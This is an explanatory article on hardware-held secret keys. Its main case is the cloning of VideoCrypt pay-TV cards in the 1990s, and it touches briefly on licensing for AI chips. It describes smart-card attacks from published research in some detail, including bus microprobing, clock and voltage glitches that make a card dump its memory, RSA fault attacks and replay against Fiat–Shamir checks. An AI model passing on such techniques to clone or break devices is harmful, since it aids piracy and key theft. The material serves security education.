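# Secret keys in chips: cloning resistance from pay-TV cards to AI accelerators and model weights

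## What a secret inside a chip is for, and who attacks it

A secret key in a chip is a number that a manufacturer stores in a device so that the device can compute with it but nobody can read it out. Bank cards, SIM cards, pay-TV cards, printer cartridges, game consoles and most recent computers contain such keys. A company can use them to decide, remotely and long after the sale, which devices can decrypt its content, which count as genuine and, in some products, which run at all. In the 2020s, engineers and policy researchers took up the same idea for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. They also applied it to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone with a copy run it.

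All of this depends on the holder of the chip being unable to read or copy the key, and the holder is often the customer the scheme restrains. In *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (2001) observed that people mostly use tamper-resistant hardware where the parties to a system distrust each other. In pay television, for example, the subscriber has the master key at home and the operator does not trust him not to use it. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) starts from the similar point that the parts of a system built on smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small computer inside, do not sit within a single trust boundary.

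### Keys, signatures and certificates

A symmetric key is a secret number that both scrambles and unscrambles a message. The sender and receiver must each have a copy, so a thief can steal it from either one.

Public-key cryptography uses two linked numbers instead. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from a well-chosen public key.

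A digital signature uses the same key pair in the other direction. The owner computes the signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Checking requires no secret, so a ticket gate that only checks signatures contains no secret key for an attacker to steal.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. A chip maker can sign the public key of every chip it makes, and anyone can then recognise those chips using only the maker's public key.

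Challenge–response lets a device prove that it holds a key without sending the key, which an eavesdropper could copy. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the device computes an answer from that number and its key, and the verifier checks the answer. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer, because the next exchange uses a different number. As Anderson explains, a SIM card uses a customer key to answer the phone network's random challenges in this way, and the network treats whoever has that key as the customer.

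The exchange shows that whoever answered could use the key at that moment, but not whether the key is still only in the chip where the maker put it. Cloning means making a second device or program that the verifier cannot tell from the genuine one, and copying the key is usually enough. A stronger cipher does not prevent this copying. The consultancy Counterpane reported in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that its staff had broken a number of algorithms but could almost always find an attack that bypassed them.

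### What the secret does

A pay-TV card decrypts content. The broadcaster sends one scrambled signal across a large region, and each card computes the keys for the channels its owner has paid for. A SIM or bank card proves identity, and a thief gains much less from breaking one. According to the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), pay-TV cards often shared one universal key, so breaking one card let an attacker mass-produce counterfeits. Someone who breaks a bank card can steal only from the account behind it, and someone who hacks their own SIM can charge calls only to their own account.

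Other chips control whether a product works. Some printers run only with a cartridge whose chip gives the correct response. A company that hires an overseas factory can issue one credential for each product the factory ships, so that units made in an unauthorised "third shift" do not work with the company's online services. In phones and computers, the root of trust (the boot code and fused secrets on which all later security checks depend) lets only approved software start. Anderson (2020) thinks secure boot does not in itself need high-grade physical protection, because its main opponent is malicious software. Proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence also belong in this group, but their attackers may well have physical access to the chip.

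The remaining job is to keep data from the machine's owner. Banks were early users, with a VISA security module that generated and checked the PINs customers type at cash machines. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes the module as basically a safe with a microcomputer in it. It kept the PINs from the bank's own programmers, so when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank could claim that no employee could have made it. Server processors now have a similar feature, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a mode that should keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. They also provide attestation, a statement signed by the chip about its identity and the software it is running.

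### One secret for all devices, or one for each

A global secret is a key or algorithm that is the same in every device. It is easy to manage and suits broadcasting, where every receiver must decode the same signal. However, an attacker who extracts it from one device compromises them all. A per-unit key is different in each device, so the maker can identify a single device or block it without affecting the others.

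Some systems fall between one secret for every device and a different secret for each. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, American engineers were designing a code lock for atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges small enough to move by jeep. A maintenance engineer who replaced the power supply might learn the code, so the same code could not be used for every weapon. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the designers settled on group codes, each shared by a small batch of warheads.

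Certificates make per-unit keys much more practical. If a system uses only symmetric keys, the device that checks a card also needs a secret, and most electronic wallets of the mid-1990s put universal secrets into shopkeepers' terminals. With signatures, each card can have its own private key while the terminal holds only public keys. The maker's certification key is then the one secret whose loss would compromise the whole system, and it never has to leave the maker's premises. Anderson and Kuhn found only "some solace" in this, because in their experience the great majority of real failures came from simple blunders in design, construction and operation.

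### Vaults, burglar alarms and seals

Steve Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, written at IBM, separates three kinds of physical protection that buyers easily run together.

Tamper resistance is construction that makes it hard to read or alter a chip's contents. Weingart compares it to a bank vault. An owner who relies on resistance alone may not learn of a theft until much later, or ever, if the thief does a neat job. A single chip has some resistance because its features are so small, though Weingart thought in 2000 that this advantage was disappearing quickly as universities acquired the tools to work at that scale.

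A tamper response mechanism erases keys or disables the device when it detects interference. In the VISA module, opening the lid triggered switches that cut power to the key memory. Later modules surrounded the circuitry with a mesh of fine conductors that an intruder would have to break. These mechanisms can also trigger by accident. A module that erases its keys when an attacker freezes it may also erase them in an aircraft hold at −40 °C, and Anderson (2020) mentions buying such modules on eBay and finding that they no longer worked when they arrived.

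Tamper evidence is construction that leaves a lasting, checkable sign of interference, such as a brittle seal or white paint that bleeds red when scratched. It does not prevent tampering, and Weingart stresses that it is worthless unless someone checks for the evidence. A bank can send an inspector round its computer rooms, but a broadcaster cannot inspect millions of cards in private homes, so a seal on a pay-TV card would give very little protection.

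### Who attacks, and with what access

IBM engineers published a classification of attackers in 1991 that the field still quotes, and Anderson and Kuhn report it as follows:

- **Class I, clever outsiders.** They are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. Their equipment is moderately sophisticated, and they tend to exploit a weakness that already exists rather than create one.
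- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders.** They have substantial specialist training and experience, some understanding of parts of the system and potential access to most of it, and often very good instruments.
- **Class III, funded organisations.** They can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills, pay for the most advanced analysis tools and design sophisticated attacks. They may recruit Class II people.

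The boundaries between the classes have blurred. USENIX's summary of Kuhn's talk on *Tamper Resistance* puts the focused ion beam workstation, a machine that cuts and redraws the wiring on a chip, within reach of attackers with up to $1,000,000 to spend. Attackers could already rent time on one when he gave the talk, and by 2020 Anderson put the rent at about a hundred dollars an hour. He calls the IBM scheme "a bit dated" for this reason, and because his own university team had come to belong in Class III.

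Even chips with a strong reputation for security could be broken cheaply. A European signals agency had described the Dallas DS5000 series as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke a member of that family, the DS5002FP, in a student laboratory in less than three months, using an ordinary computer, a home-made circuit that cost under $100 and a test clip that cost around $200. Under IBM's scheme, this was a Class I attack. He did not need to open the chip, because he found a flaw in how it encrypted its traffic with external memory.

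Anderson and Kuhn write that the critical question is "always whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access to the device". The VISA module had an obvious weakness, because a service engineer could disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next. This did not worry banks much, since they kept the modules under observation and controlled service visits. A pay-TV pirate works unobserved and can buy as many cards as he likes to practise on. Even the designers of nuclear weapons do not rely on the device alone, but also use armed forces and unannounced inspections to protect it. After reading a draft of the paper, a senior official at a military agency confirmed to Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

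### When an attack pays

If cost and delay are all that a designer can buy, the useful question is how much of them is enough. Let N be the number of devices or copies, v the gain from each, F the cost of developing the attack and c the cost of repeating it. The attack pays when

**N·v > F + N·c**

If v > c, this is the same as N > F/(v − c), so the attacker breaks even at F/(v − c) devices. If v ≤ c, no number of devices is enough.

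The closest published basis is Herley (2016), *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Herley argues that a criminal who wants money must gain more on average than his attacks cost, counting failed attempts and the work of turning access into cash. He separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises when the number of targets doubles, from those whose cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. He classes physical side-channel attacks, which use information leaked through a chip's timing, power use or emissions, as unscalable because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. Herley is writing about Internet crime, and this example needs care when applied to chips, because a pirate after a global secret needs access to only one card and can use his own.

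People who certify smart cards already work with something like F and c. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is a draft from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that the EU's certification group endorsed in March 2025. It tells evaluators to score "identification", the effort of creating and demonstrating an attack, separately from "exploitation", the effort of repeating it on another device. Exploitation normally earns no points if identification has exposed a master key common to every device, because the instructions passed to the next attacker will contain the key. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, show the same division still in use. The points measure only difficulty, and the two scores are added together. The total alone does not show which kind of cost produced it, which is what matters most for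 the economics.

A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every unit of a type at almost no extra cost. As Schneier writes in *Class Breaks*, "It only takes one smart person", and software can do the rest. In a per-unit break, the attacker must pay the main cost again for each device. Suppose, for example, that an attack costs $500,000 to develop, each unlocked device brings in $200, and the attacker hopes to unlock 10,000 devices.

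| Invented figures | Class break | Per-unit break |
|---|---|---|
| Development, F | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Repetition per device, c | $2 | $1,000 |
| Total cost for 10,000 devices | $520,000 | $10,500,000 |
| Total gain | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Result | $1,480,000 profit | $8,500,000 loss |

The class break becomes profitable at 2,526 devices, but the per-unit break never does, because the attacker loses another $800 on each additional device. If each device were worth $30,000 to the attacker and nothing else changed, the per-unit break would become profitable at the eighteenth device. So a repetition cost that protects a cheap consumer product may do almost nothing to protect an expensive one.

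Per-unit keys do not guarantee a large c. The Dallas chip had a different key in every device, yet once Kuhn had built his rig, repeating the attack presumably took little more than the rig and some patience. An attacker who has extracted one per-unit key can also put it into ten thousand clones, though the maker then has a chance to notice the duplicates and revoke the key, so that the rest of the system refuses it. In one ENISA example, a card holds only individual keys and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, which makes an extraction that takes a week impractical. In another, the card holds system-wide keys, and an extraction that takes a year may still succeed.

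The inequality fits attackers who want measurable revenue. Academics break chips for glory, as Anderson (2020) notes, and once they publish, F falls to almost nothing for later attackers. N can also be 1. If one device holds something worth $10 million to an attacker, the per-unit break in the example costs $501,000 and is profitable on the first device.

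## The 1990s: VideoCrypt and one secret shared by every card

British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), the largest pay-TV company in the United Kingdom, scrambled its analogue satellite channels with VideoCrypt, a system that the security company News Datacom introduced in 1989. Its designers expected someone to break it eventually and planned for recovery. The VideoCrypt patent, Cohen and Hashkes's *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*, describes identical decoders that contain no secret keys. The secret is in a smart card that the subscriber plugs into the decoder. If the secret leaks, the broadcaster can send out new cards without replacing the decoders.

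However, all the cards performed the same secret calculation. Cohen and Hashkes present this as a particular feature of the invention, along with letting subscribers take their cards to another house and watch their channels there.

### From a broadcast message to a clear picture

Markus Kuhn, who broke the Dallas chip at the University of Erlangen, also collected what outsiders had learned about VideoCrypt. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, gives the sequence from studio to screen:

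1. The station cuts each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swaps the two pieces. If the digits are pixels, the line 0123456789 might go out as 4567890123. The sound goes out unscrambled.
2. Several times a second, a computer at the station sends a 32-byte message in the invisible lines at the top of the picture, much as teletext does. The decoder passes each message to the card.
3. About every 2.5 seconds, the card puts one of these messages through a secret hash function, a calculation that mixes its input so thoroughly that outsiders cannot work out the method from examples. The result is a 60-bit control word, the short-lived key for the next few seconds of picture.
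4. The decoder uses the control word to start a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the cut point for every line. The station runs the same generator from the same starting value, so the decoder can swap the pieces back.

The station never broadcasts the control word. In the patent, the station's own smart card computes it from the same message.

Each subscriber's card also had its own number, and the messages carried commands for particular cards. One message could address up to 16 cards whose numbers shared the same first four bytes. A command could deactivate a whole card or just one channel. The card then stopped giving the right control word, and the screen showed THIS CHANNEL IS BLOCKED.

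Every decoder tuned to a channel needed the same 60-bit control word at the same moment. Every card calculated it from the same message and the same secret, without using the card number. The card's software checked whether the owner had paid and released the control word only if they had. Only this check depended on the individual subscriber, so anyone who learned the secret could write a program that calculated the control word and skipped the check.

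The messages also carried a four-byte signature so that the card could reject commands that did not come from the station. Kuhn found that this signature was an intermediate result of the same secret hash, not a public-key signature. Someone who extracted the hash from a card could therefore forge BSkyB's commands as well as decrypt its pictures.

### Keeping deactivation messages from the card

The earliest attacks did not touch the shared secret. Subscribers paid for a genuine card, cancelled, and prevented the card from recording the cancellation.

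They could do this because the card's permanent memory needed a higher voltage for writing than for reading. As Anderson and Kuhn explain, early cards received this voltage from the decoder through a separate contact. BSkyB-style systems sent out cards with every channel enabled, then broadcast signals to switch off the channels a subscriber had not bought. If the subscriber covered the contact with tape, or limited the voltage inside the decoder, these signals had no lasting effect.

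In *VideoCrypt* (2022), John McCormac calls this the system's "first real disaster". McCormac edited *Hack Watch News*, which followed television piracy, and wrote the article in the summer of 1993 (it was reposted in 2022). According to *A basic intro to VideoCrypt*, something similar had happened in 1990, while the system was still in testing, and Sky defeated it easily. BSkyB issued a new batch of cards on which the trick failed, and later pay-TV cards generated the higher voltage on the chip itself.

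Hackers then turned to the decoder. One of its chips, which News Datacom called the Verifier, handled all traffic with the card. They rewrote the chip's program to block deactivation messages. McCormac reports that this version worked too poorly for pirates to sell and that BSkyB responded with another batch of cards. But the weakness remained, because the Verifier's program had no protection against reading and the decoders were already in people's homes.

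In both cases, BSkyB relied on a card to disable itself after receiving a message through equipment that the subscriber controlled. If the message did not arrive, the company had no other way to shut out that one card. It could change the secret, but then every honest subscriber would need a new card.

### The leak of 1993 and the £99 card

In early 1993, someone obtained the secret hash functions of several VideoCrypt broadcasters, including BSkyB, the Adult Channel and JSTV. Most of them used the same hash and signature algorithm with a different 32-byte table of key values for each station, so the damage spread well beyond one company's customers.

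Kuhn did not know how the secret got out. He thought someone at News Datacom might have released it, or someone might have read it from a card's memory, which was very difficult but possible in theory. The cards of that generation, the 07 series, had a bug that made them return as many bytes as the decoder requested, even if this included part of their working memory. Kuhn did not identify this bug as the source of the leak.

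Once the secret was known, a clone card was easy to make. It needed a small circuit board and a cheap microcontroller that could run the hash and exchange data with the decoder. Its program was considerably simpler than the genuine one because it left out the software for activation, deactivation and pay-per-view. McCormac received a pirate card on 8 June 1993. It was about 16 millimetres longer than the official card and cost £99, less than the subscription for the channels it opened. Pirates also sold the same program in a replacement Verifier chip, which let the decoder work without a card.

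This class break cost very little to repeat, and the pirates had many potential customers abroad because BSkyB sold subscriptions only to British addresses. Hackaday's *How Star Trek Breached the Defences of a Major Broadcaster* (2024) traces part of the trouble to German fans who had no legal way to watch *Star Trek: The Next Generation* on Sky. Kuhn was one of them. His program Season7, named after the show's seventh season, made an ordinary PC behave like a Sky card when a simple adapter connected it to the decoder. People in Britain without Internet access shared the program on floppy disks. The *Hackaday* writer, who used it at the time, remembers it as "cumbersome and unreliable" because BSkyB kept changing things.

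Nobody has a firm count of the clones. McCormac's 1995 article *Has DSS Been Hacked?* puts the number of pirate VideoCrypt cards at 500,000 but does not explain where the figure comes from.

### The identity check that should have stopped the clones

VideoCrypt included a test for counterfeit cards, which used Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's method for a card to prove that it holds a secret number without revealing it. Each card had its own identity secret, so a clone that contained only the shared hash should have failed the test.

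The manufacturer multiplies two large primes to get N, which can be public. Each card has a public number V and a secret number S, chosen so that S² leaves the remainder V when divided by N (written S² = V mod N). Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate S from V. If N is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to do this without the primes. VideoCrypt used 512-bit numbers.

For example, suppose N = 7 × 11 = 77 and S = 9, so V = 9² mod 77 = 4. The card chooses a random number R, say 5, and sends X = R² mod N = 25. The decoder then sends the card a question Q from the broadcaster, which is randomly 0 or 1. If Q is 0, the card must answer with R. If Q is 1, it must answer with R × S mod N.

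| Question | Card's answer, Y | Y² mod 77 | Decoder compares this with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 0 | 5 | 25 | X = 25 |
| Q = 1 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 2025 mod 77 = 23 | X × V = 25 × 4 = 100, and 100 mod 77 = 23 |

Both answers pass. An impostor who does not know S can prepare for either question but not for both. To pass Q = 1, for example, he can pick the answer 3 in advance and send X = 60, because 60 × 4 = 240 leaves the remainder 9, which is 3². But he has to send X before he sees Q, so he will be caught out about half the time, and his chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. (With numbers this small he could also just notice that 2 is a square root of 4 and use it instead of 9.)

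This security depends on a new R in every round. *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Kuhn, attributes the failure to the decoder, which kept no record of earlier values of X. A pirate could record four numbers from a genuine card (here V = 4, X = 25 and the answers 5 and 45) and put them in every clone. The clone sends 4 and 25 each time, then answers 5 to one question and 45 to the other. These answers pass the decoder's arithmetic check in every round, and the decoder cannot detect that X is always the same.

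The card must never repeat R, whatever the decoder does. If it gives both answers for the same R, it reveals its secret, because dividing 45 by 5 yields S = 9. A pirate who knows S can program his clones to choose a new R each time, and they will pass even if the decoder remembers every X.

In practice, pirates may not have needed any of this. Kuhn notes that the first generation of decoders did not reject cards that failed the test. Cohen and Hashkes's design also had the decoder blacklist card numbers, which could have caught thousands of clones with the same V. But a blacklist is useless if a clone can present a false number and keep working.

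### Countermeasure signals and new cards

BSkyB's quickest response to the clones was the countermeasure signal, a broadcast message designed to make pirate cards fail while genuine cards kept working. The pirates had taken shortcuts in their software, so although clones answered ordinary messages correctly, they reacted to very odd ones slightly differently from genuine cards. BSkyB and News Datacom found these differences and broadcast messages that triggered them.

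They did this several times in 1993 and 1995. It cost them far less than posting new cards, and the pirates had to update clones they had already sold. But the signals left the secret unchanged, so the pirates only had to find and correct a small error in the clone's program, which Kuhn writes was quite easy each time.

A new card did change the secret. BSkyB originally planned to replace its cards every three months, before hackers could break them, but McCormac says it abandoned the plan because of the cost. He also says the company had an 08 card ready but dropped it because it was almost identical to the broken 07. It instead brought forward the 09 card, which had a different architecture and a very different algorithm, and began sending it out in February 1994.

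On 18 May 1994, BSkyB switched to the 09 algorithm and all the clones stopped working. According to McCormac, the switch came ten months ahead of schedule. Kuhn found a hint of a smaller change of plan in the broadcasts, where a counter of months since January 1989 jumped that day from May's value to August's.

The 09 card added small instructions that hackers named nanocommands, which made countermeasure signals much more powerful. They were hidden where card numbers normally went and let BSkyB reprogram cards over the air. Some jumped into deliberately obscure parts of the card's own machine code, so the result would be hard to imitate on a clone with a different processor.

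It also gave hackers a new way to attack the card. Someone sold preliminary 09 code at an auction in London in June 1994, and hackers worked out what each nanocommand did as BSkyB used it. One fed a byte of the card's memory into the hash, and another stopped the calculation and output the result so far. A hacker who knew the algorithm and the result just before that byte went in could try all 256 possible values and see which one produced the card's output. The recovered bytes needed further decryption, but by McCormac's account the system was completely compromised about four months after the auction. By then, hackers could activate every channel on a genuine Sky card without BSkyB's involvement.

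BSkyB switched again, to the 10 card, on 31 October 1995. Kuhn (2000) explains in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* that the card contained a second chip, made specially for BSkyB, beside the Siemens security processor. Two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, independently reconstructed the algorithm, but it never became public and Season7 could not use it.

Kuhn's slides show one attack on this card. Pirates used conductive silver ink to rewire a genuine card so that an external processor, the Dallas DS5002FP, could take over from the card's own processor and work with the custom chip. Each such device presumably used up one genuine card, which made it much more expensive to reproduce than the £99 clone. Pirates had a reason to want a secure chip, since rivals routinely extracted programs from the common microcontroller in most VideoCrypt clones. Kuhn's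 own attack on the Dallas chip had already recovered the secrets of some pay-TV systems that used it.

Specialists also broke the 11 and 12 cards but chose not to make this public. By 2000, Kuhn thought News Datacom, by then called NDS, probably made the most secure smart-card processors on the market. The company had also taken action against the pirates of the 10 card, and a European directive required member states to outlaw commercial pay-TV cloning by May 2000. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better chips and how much from the law. BSkyB ended its VideoCrypt broadcasts on 1 October 2001 and moved its viewers to a digital system.

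### Recovering the picture without a key

New cards could not fix two other weaknesses. The first was that all cards gave the same answer to the same message, so one subscriber could pass the answers to other people's decoders (discussed in the section on DirecTV and card sharing). The second was in the scrambled picture itself.

Neighbouring lines in a television picture are usually almost identical. *Videocrypt Cryptanalysis* (Kuhn, 1994) describes a program, AntiSky, that slides each scrambled line round until it best matches the line above. This aligns the lines with one another, but the whole picture may still be shifted, and small errors make it drift sideways. A second step looks for the seam where the left and right edges of the original picture meet, and moves it back to the border. VideoCrypt made the seam easier to find because it never cut a line within about 12% of the picture's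 edge.

The program does not guess the 60-bit control word, so a longer one would not have helped. The blog Lair Of The Multimedia Guru (2006) points out that testing every combination of cuts in a 288-line picture would require comparing 256²⁸⁸ pictures. Comparing only neighbouring lines takes about 19 million line comparisons, and Kuhn's method needs fewer still.

In 1994, AntiSky took about seven seconds to unscramble each picture on a Sun workstation. In *AntiSky*, Kuhn shows a recovered picture beside one that Sky had broadcast unscrambled a fraction of a second earlier. The recovered pictures were black and white because European television sets average the colours of neighbouring lines, and the scrambling had put unrelated colours next to each other. Kuhn estimated that ten fast workstations could almost keep up with live television at a much lower resolution. The equipment cost far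 more than a subscription, so this was not a practical way to watch Sky.

This approach could be practical for someone who wanted information rather than entertainment. According to *Cryptanalysis of intercepted Israeli drone feeds* (samvartaka, 2016), a training manual from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recommended it for intercepted drone video with lines cut in this way, and mentioned AntiSky. Descrambling in near real time took considerable computing power, but an analyst could recover single frames to see what the drone was filming.

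### The lessons Kuhn drew

Kuhn's slides end with lessons from pay-TV piracy, the first of which is that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance of making a million dollars from it. VideoCrypt's history supports the point about money better than the timescale. Pirates took months to break the 09 card, and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that getting at the new algorithm took a long time after each card change.

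He also thought that obscure programming and custom processors work for only a few days, and that designers should rely on keys they can change easily. The obscurity of the nanocommands backfired, but the custom chip in the 10 card did somewhat better, since its algorithm stayed out of free software like Season7 even after two commercial pirates had it.

In Kuhn's view, operators have to plan for recovery from the start, treat countermeasure signals, key updates and replacement cards as routine work, and keep buying and studying pirate devices. BSkyB had replaceable cards from the beginning but replaced them less often than it had planned. Kuhn also warned that real-time image processing would eventually defeat analogue and hybrid systems, which follows directly from AntiSky. Digital encryption removed that weakness.

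The most widely applicable lesson is that the smart cards of the day were unsuitable for holding global secrets. Anderson and Kuhn's design rule was that breaking into a moderate number of cards or terminals should not be disastrous for the whole system. With VideoCrypt, breaking into one card was enough to compromise the whole system. Kuhn proposed giving each card a different selection from a large pool of keys, so that a broadcaster could recover from a break by replacing only a few cards.

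## From 1996: how keys are read out of smart cards, and the defences

Nobody outside the industry established how the VideoCrypt secret got out in 1993, but the methods for taking secrets from smart cards soon became public. Anderson and Kuhn described several in 1996. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, then gave a fuller account. By that time, they wrote, pirates had reverse engineered almost every type of smart-card processor used in European pay television. They sort the attacks into four families:

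- Microprobing: the attacker opens the chip and touches its internal wiring with fine needles, to read or change the signals.
- Software attacks: the attacker sends the chip messages through its normal connection and exploits a mistake in its protocols, ciphers or programs.
- Eavesdropping: the attacker measures a side channel, such as the chip's power use or radio emissions, while it works.
- Fault injection: the attacker disturbs the chip's power, clock or circuits so that it makes a useful mistake.

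Microprobing takes hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroys the chip's packaging. The other three attacks usually leave the card unharmed. Once someone has prepared one of them for a particular type of card and version of its software, they can usually repeat it on another such card within seconds, using equipment that looks like an ordinary card reader. In the first section's inequality, microprobing has a high repetition cost c and the others have a low one. The owner of an undamaged card may never notice the attack, in which case nobody asks for the key to be revoked.

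### Microprobing

A smart-card chip contains a processor, a permanent memory that holds the keys, and a bus, the set of parallel wires that connects them. Exposing the chip is easy. Anderson and Kuhn dissolved the packaging with materials from a pharmacy, and the chip still worked.

Reading keys from individual memory cells is usually impractical, but everything the processor uses has to travel over the bus. A bus usually has more than 20 wires, and it is hard to keep a probing needle on each one. Kömmerling and Kuhn needed only two to four needles, because they could make the card repeat the same transaction, record a few wires each time and combine the recordings.

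This yields only what the card reads during that transaction, and some bank cards do not read their important keys until they have checked that the cash machine is genuine. The attacker can get around this limit by altering the processor. Its program counter holds the address of the next instruction and normally counts up until a jump instruction changes it. If the attacker cuts the right connection, the processor ignores jumps and reads through the whole memory in order.

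Some programmers had made even this unnecessary by writing software that checked the whole memory for changes after every reset. They believed this made tampering harder, but the check sent every byte of the memory, including the keys, across the bus each time the card started.

| Equipment | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for removing the packaging | $30 | Anderson and Kuhn, 1996 |
| Second-hand microscope with home-made needle holders | under $10,000 | Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999 |
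| New microprobing workstation | tens of thousands of dollars, or over $100,000 for the best | Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999 |
| Laser cutter for exposing single wires | about the same again | Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999 |
| Focused ion beam workstation | several million dollars | Anderson and Kuhn, 1996 |
| Focused ion beam workstation | under $500,000, or a few hundred dollars an hour to rent | Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999 |

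The two prices for an ion beam workstation are far apart, and neither paper explains why. The rental price probably matters more, since a pirate needs the machine for hours rather than years.

The main defence is a shield mesh, an extra layer of fine wires over the circuit that triggers an alarm if an attacker cuts or short-circuits one. Kömmerling and Kuhn found mistakes in commercial meshes. One chip's data bus extended several micrometres beyond its mesh, where an attacker could reach it. In other products, a broken mesh only set a warning flag and left the card's software to erase the keys, but a common way of reading the memory begins by stopping the processor from running that software properly. An attacker can also use an ion beam to drill between the wires of a mesh without these flaws.

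Makers have to test every chip, and the test circuits give easy access to the whole memory. Smart-card makers disconnected these circuits after testing by blowing a fuse, but attackers learned to reconnect it. Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed placing each chip's test connections on its neighbour on the silicon wafer, so that sawing the chips apart would cut the connections permanently. They also designed a program counter that could not advance more than 127 bytes without a jump. Both measures were cheap, but they still saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with an ion beam.

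### Expensive study, cheap attack

Kömmerling and Kuhn observed that attacks often start with invasive reverse engineering, which then helps the pirate develop a cheaper method that works on other cards without opening them. Memory that contains no keys may still contain the programs that handle them, and these can reveal a mistake that an attacker can exploit from outside the chip. They had seen this many times in pay television.

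The best-known case outside pay television is MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that NXP sold for public transport and building access. London's Oyster card used it. The card and the reader authenticated each other with a secret cipher and a 48-bit key. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, with a hacker who goes by Starbug, photographed the chip layer by layer and worked out the cipher from its logic gates. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen also reconstructed it, largely by studying the messages between cards and readers. In 2008, the Nijmegen group showed it could recover a key from recorded radio traffic in less than a second on an ordinary computer. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the group from publishing, but the judge refused.

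A transport company could give every MIFARE Classic card different keys, but as with the Dallas chip, this did little to make the attack harder to repeat. A thief needed only cheap radio equipment and seconds or minutes per card.

Encrypting the memory is another defence against tapping the bus, and Kuhn defeated it in the Dallas DS5002FP. This processor kept its program encrypted in a separate memory chip and decrypted each byte as it fetched it. Without the key, Kuhn replaced the encrypted instructions with guesses, more than 300 times a second, until the processor did something he recognised, such as sending a value to its output. The chip encrypted only one byte at a time, so once he found such an instruction, he could try all 256 values of the next byte and record what each one decrypted to. After repeating this for several addresses, he could write a short encrypted program that sent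 out the contents of the memory.

The designers had added dummy memory accesses to confuse anyone watching the bus, and a stronger cipher would not have helped. The problem was that the chip accepted whatever bytes it received and the attacker could test so few possibilities at a time. Larger blocks and a check that nobody has altered the data would fix this, but they take extra memory and time. (The section on processors that sign statements about themselves returns to encrypted memory in servers.)

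### One wrong instruction

A processor moves to the next step at each tick of its clock. If a tick comes too early, some circuits store the old value because the new one has not arrived. A brief drop in the supply voltage can have a similar effect. Smart cards are especially exposed to these disturbances, called glitches, because they get their power and clock signal from the reader, which the attacker controls.

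Anderson and Kuhn give the example of a routine that most cards contain in some form, for sending an answer to the reader:

1. Set a counter to the length of the answer.
2. If the counter is zero, stop.
3. Send the byte at the current memory address.
4. Move to the next address and subtract one from the counter.
5. Go back to step 2.

If a glitch makes the processor skip the "stop" when the counter reaches zero, the card sends one byte too many and subtracts one from zero. In an eight-bit counter the result is 255, so the card sends another 255 bytes from the next part of memory, which may include the keys. The attacker can find a glitch that works by restarting the card repeatedly and varying the glitch each time until an unexpected byte appears.

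The same method can make a card skip the instruction that rejects a wrong password. It can also stop a cipher after one round of scrambling, which leaves it easy to break. In one card that Anderson and Kuhn mention, a slightly low voltage made the random number generator produce almost all ones.

A fault in a calculation can be as useful to an attacker as a fault in a program. Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed this in 1997 for RSA signatures. The signer's private key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product, N, is part of the public key. To save time, many cards calculate a signature once with p and once with q, then combine the results. If only one of these calculations goes wrong, an attacker can work out the primes from the faulty signature.

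For example, take N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a public exponent of 7. The correct signature on the message 2 is 30, because 30⁷ leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 77. Now suppose a glitch spoils the calculation with 11 and the card sends 16 instead. Anyone can calculate that 16⁷ leaves the remainder 58, which differs from the message by 56. Only the half of the signature that used 7 was correct, so 56 is a multiple of 7 but not of 11. The largest number that divides both 56 and 77 is therefore 7, one of the secret primes. This method is still quick when N has hundreds of digits. A card can protect itself by checking each signature before sending it, which takes a little extra time.

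The obvious defence against glitches is a sensor that resets the card when the voltage or clock leaves its normal range, but such sensors can raise false alarms. One family of processors had a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock, but the clock also fluctuates wildly when a card powers up. This caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the sensor and left the choice to application programmers, few of whom used it. To avoid false alarms, many voltage sensors ignored very short disturbances, which are the kind a glitch attack uses. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that combined disturbances of clock and power could reliably make some widely used processors skip instructions, and they thought software alone could do little about this.

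A card can also generate its own clock signal, so that an outsider cannot shorten a tick. But this does not help if the attacker can reach the circuits.

### A camera flash

Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002) presented an attack that uses light to switch on a chip's transistors. Light makes a transistor conduct, so an attacker can switch one on at a chosen moment by aiming a flash at the right spot. The attacker has to open the packaging but does not have to touch the wiring or cut through the chip's protective layer. Skorobogatov and Anderson called this kind of attack semi-invasive.

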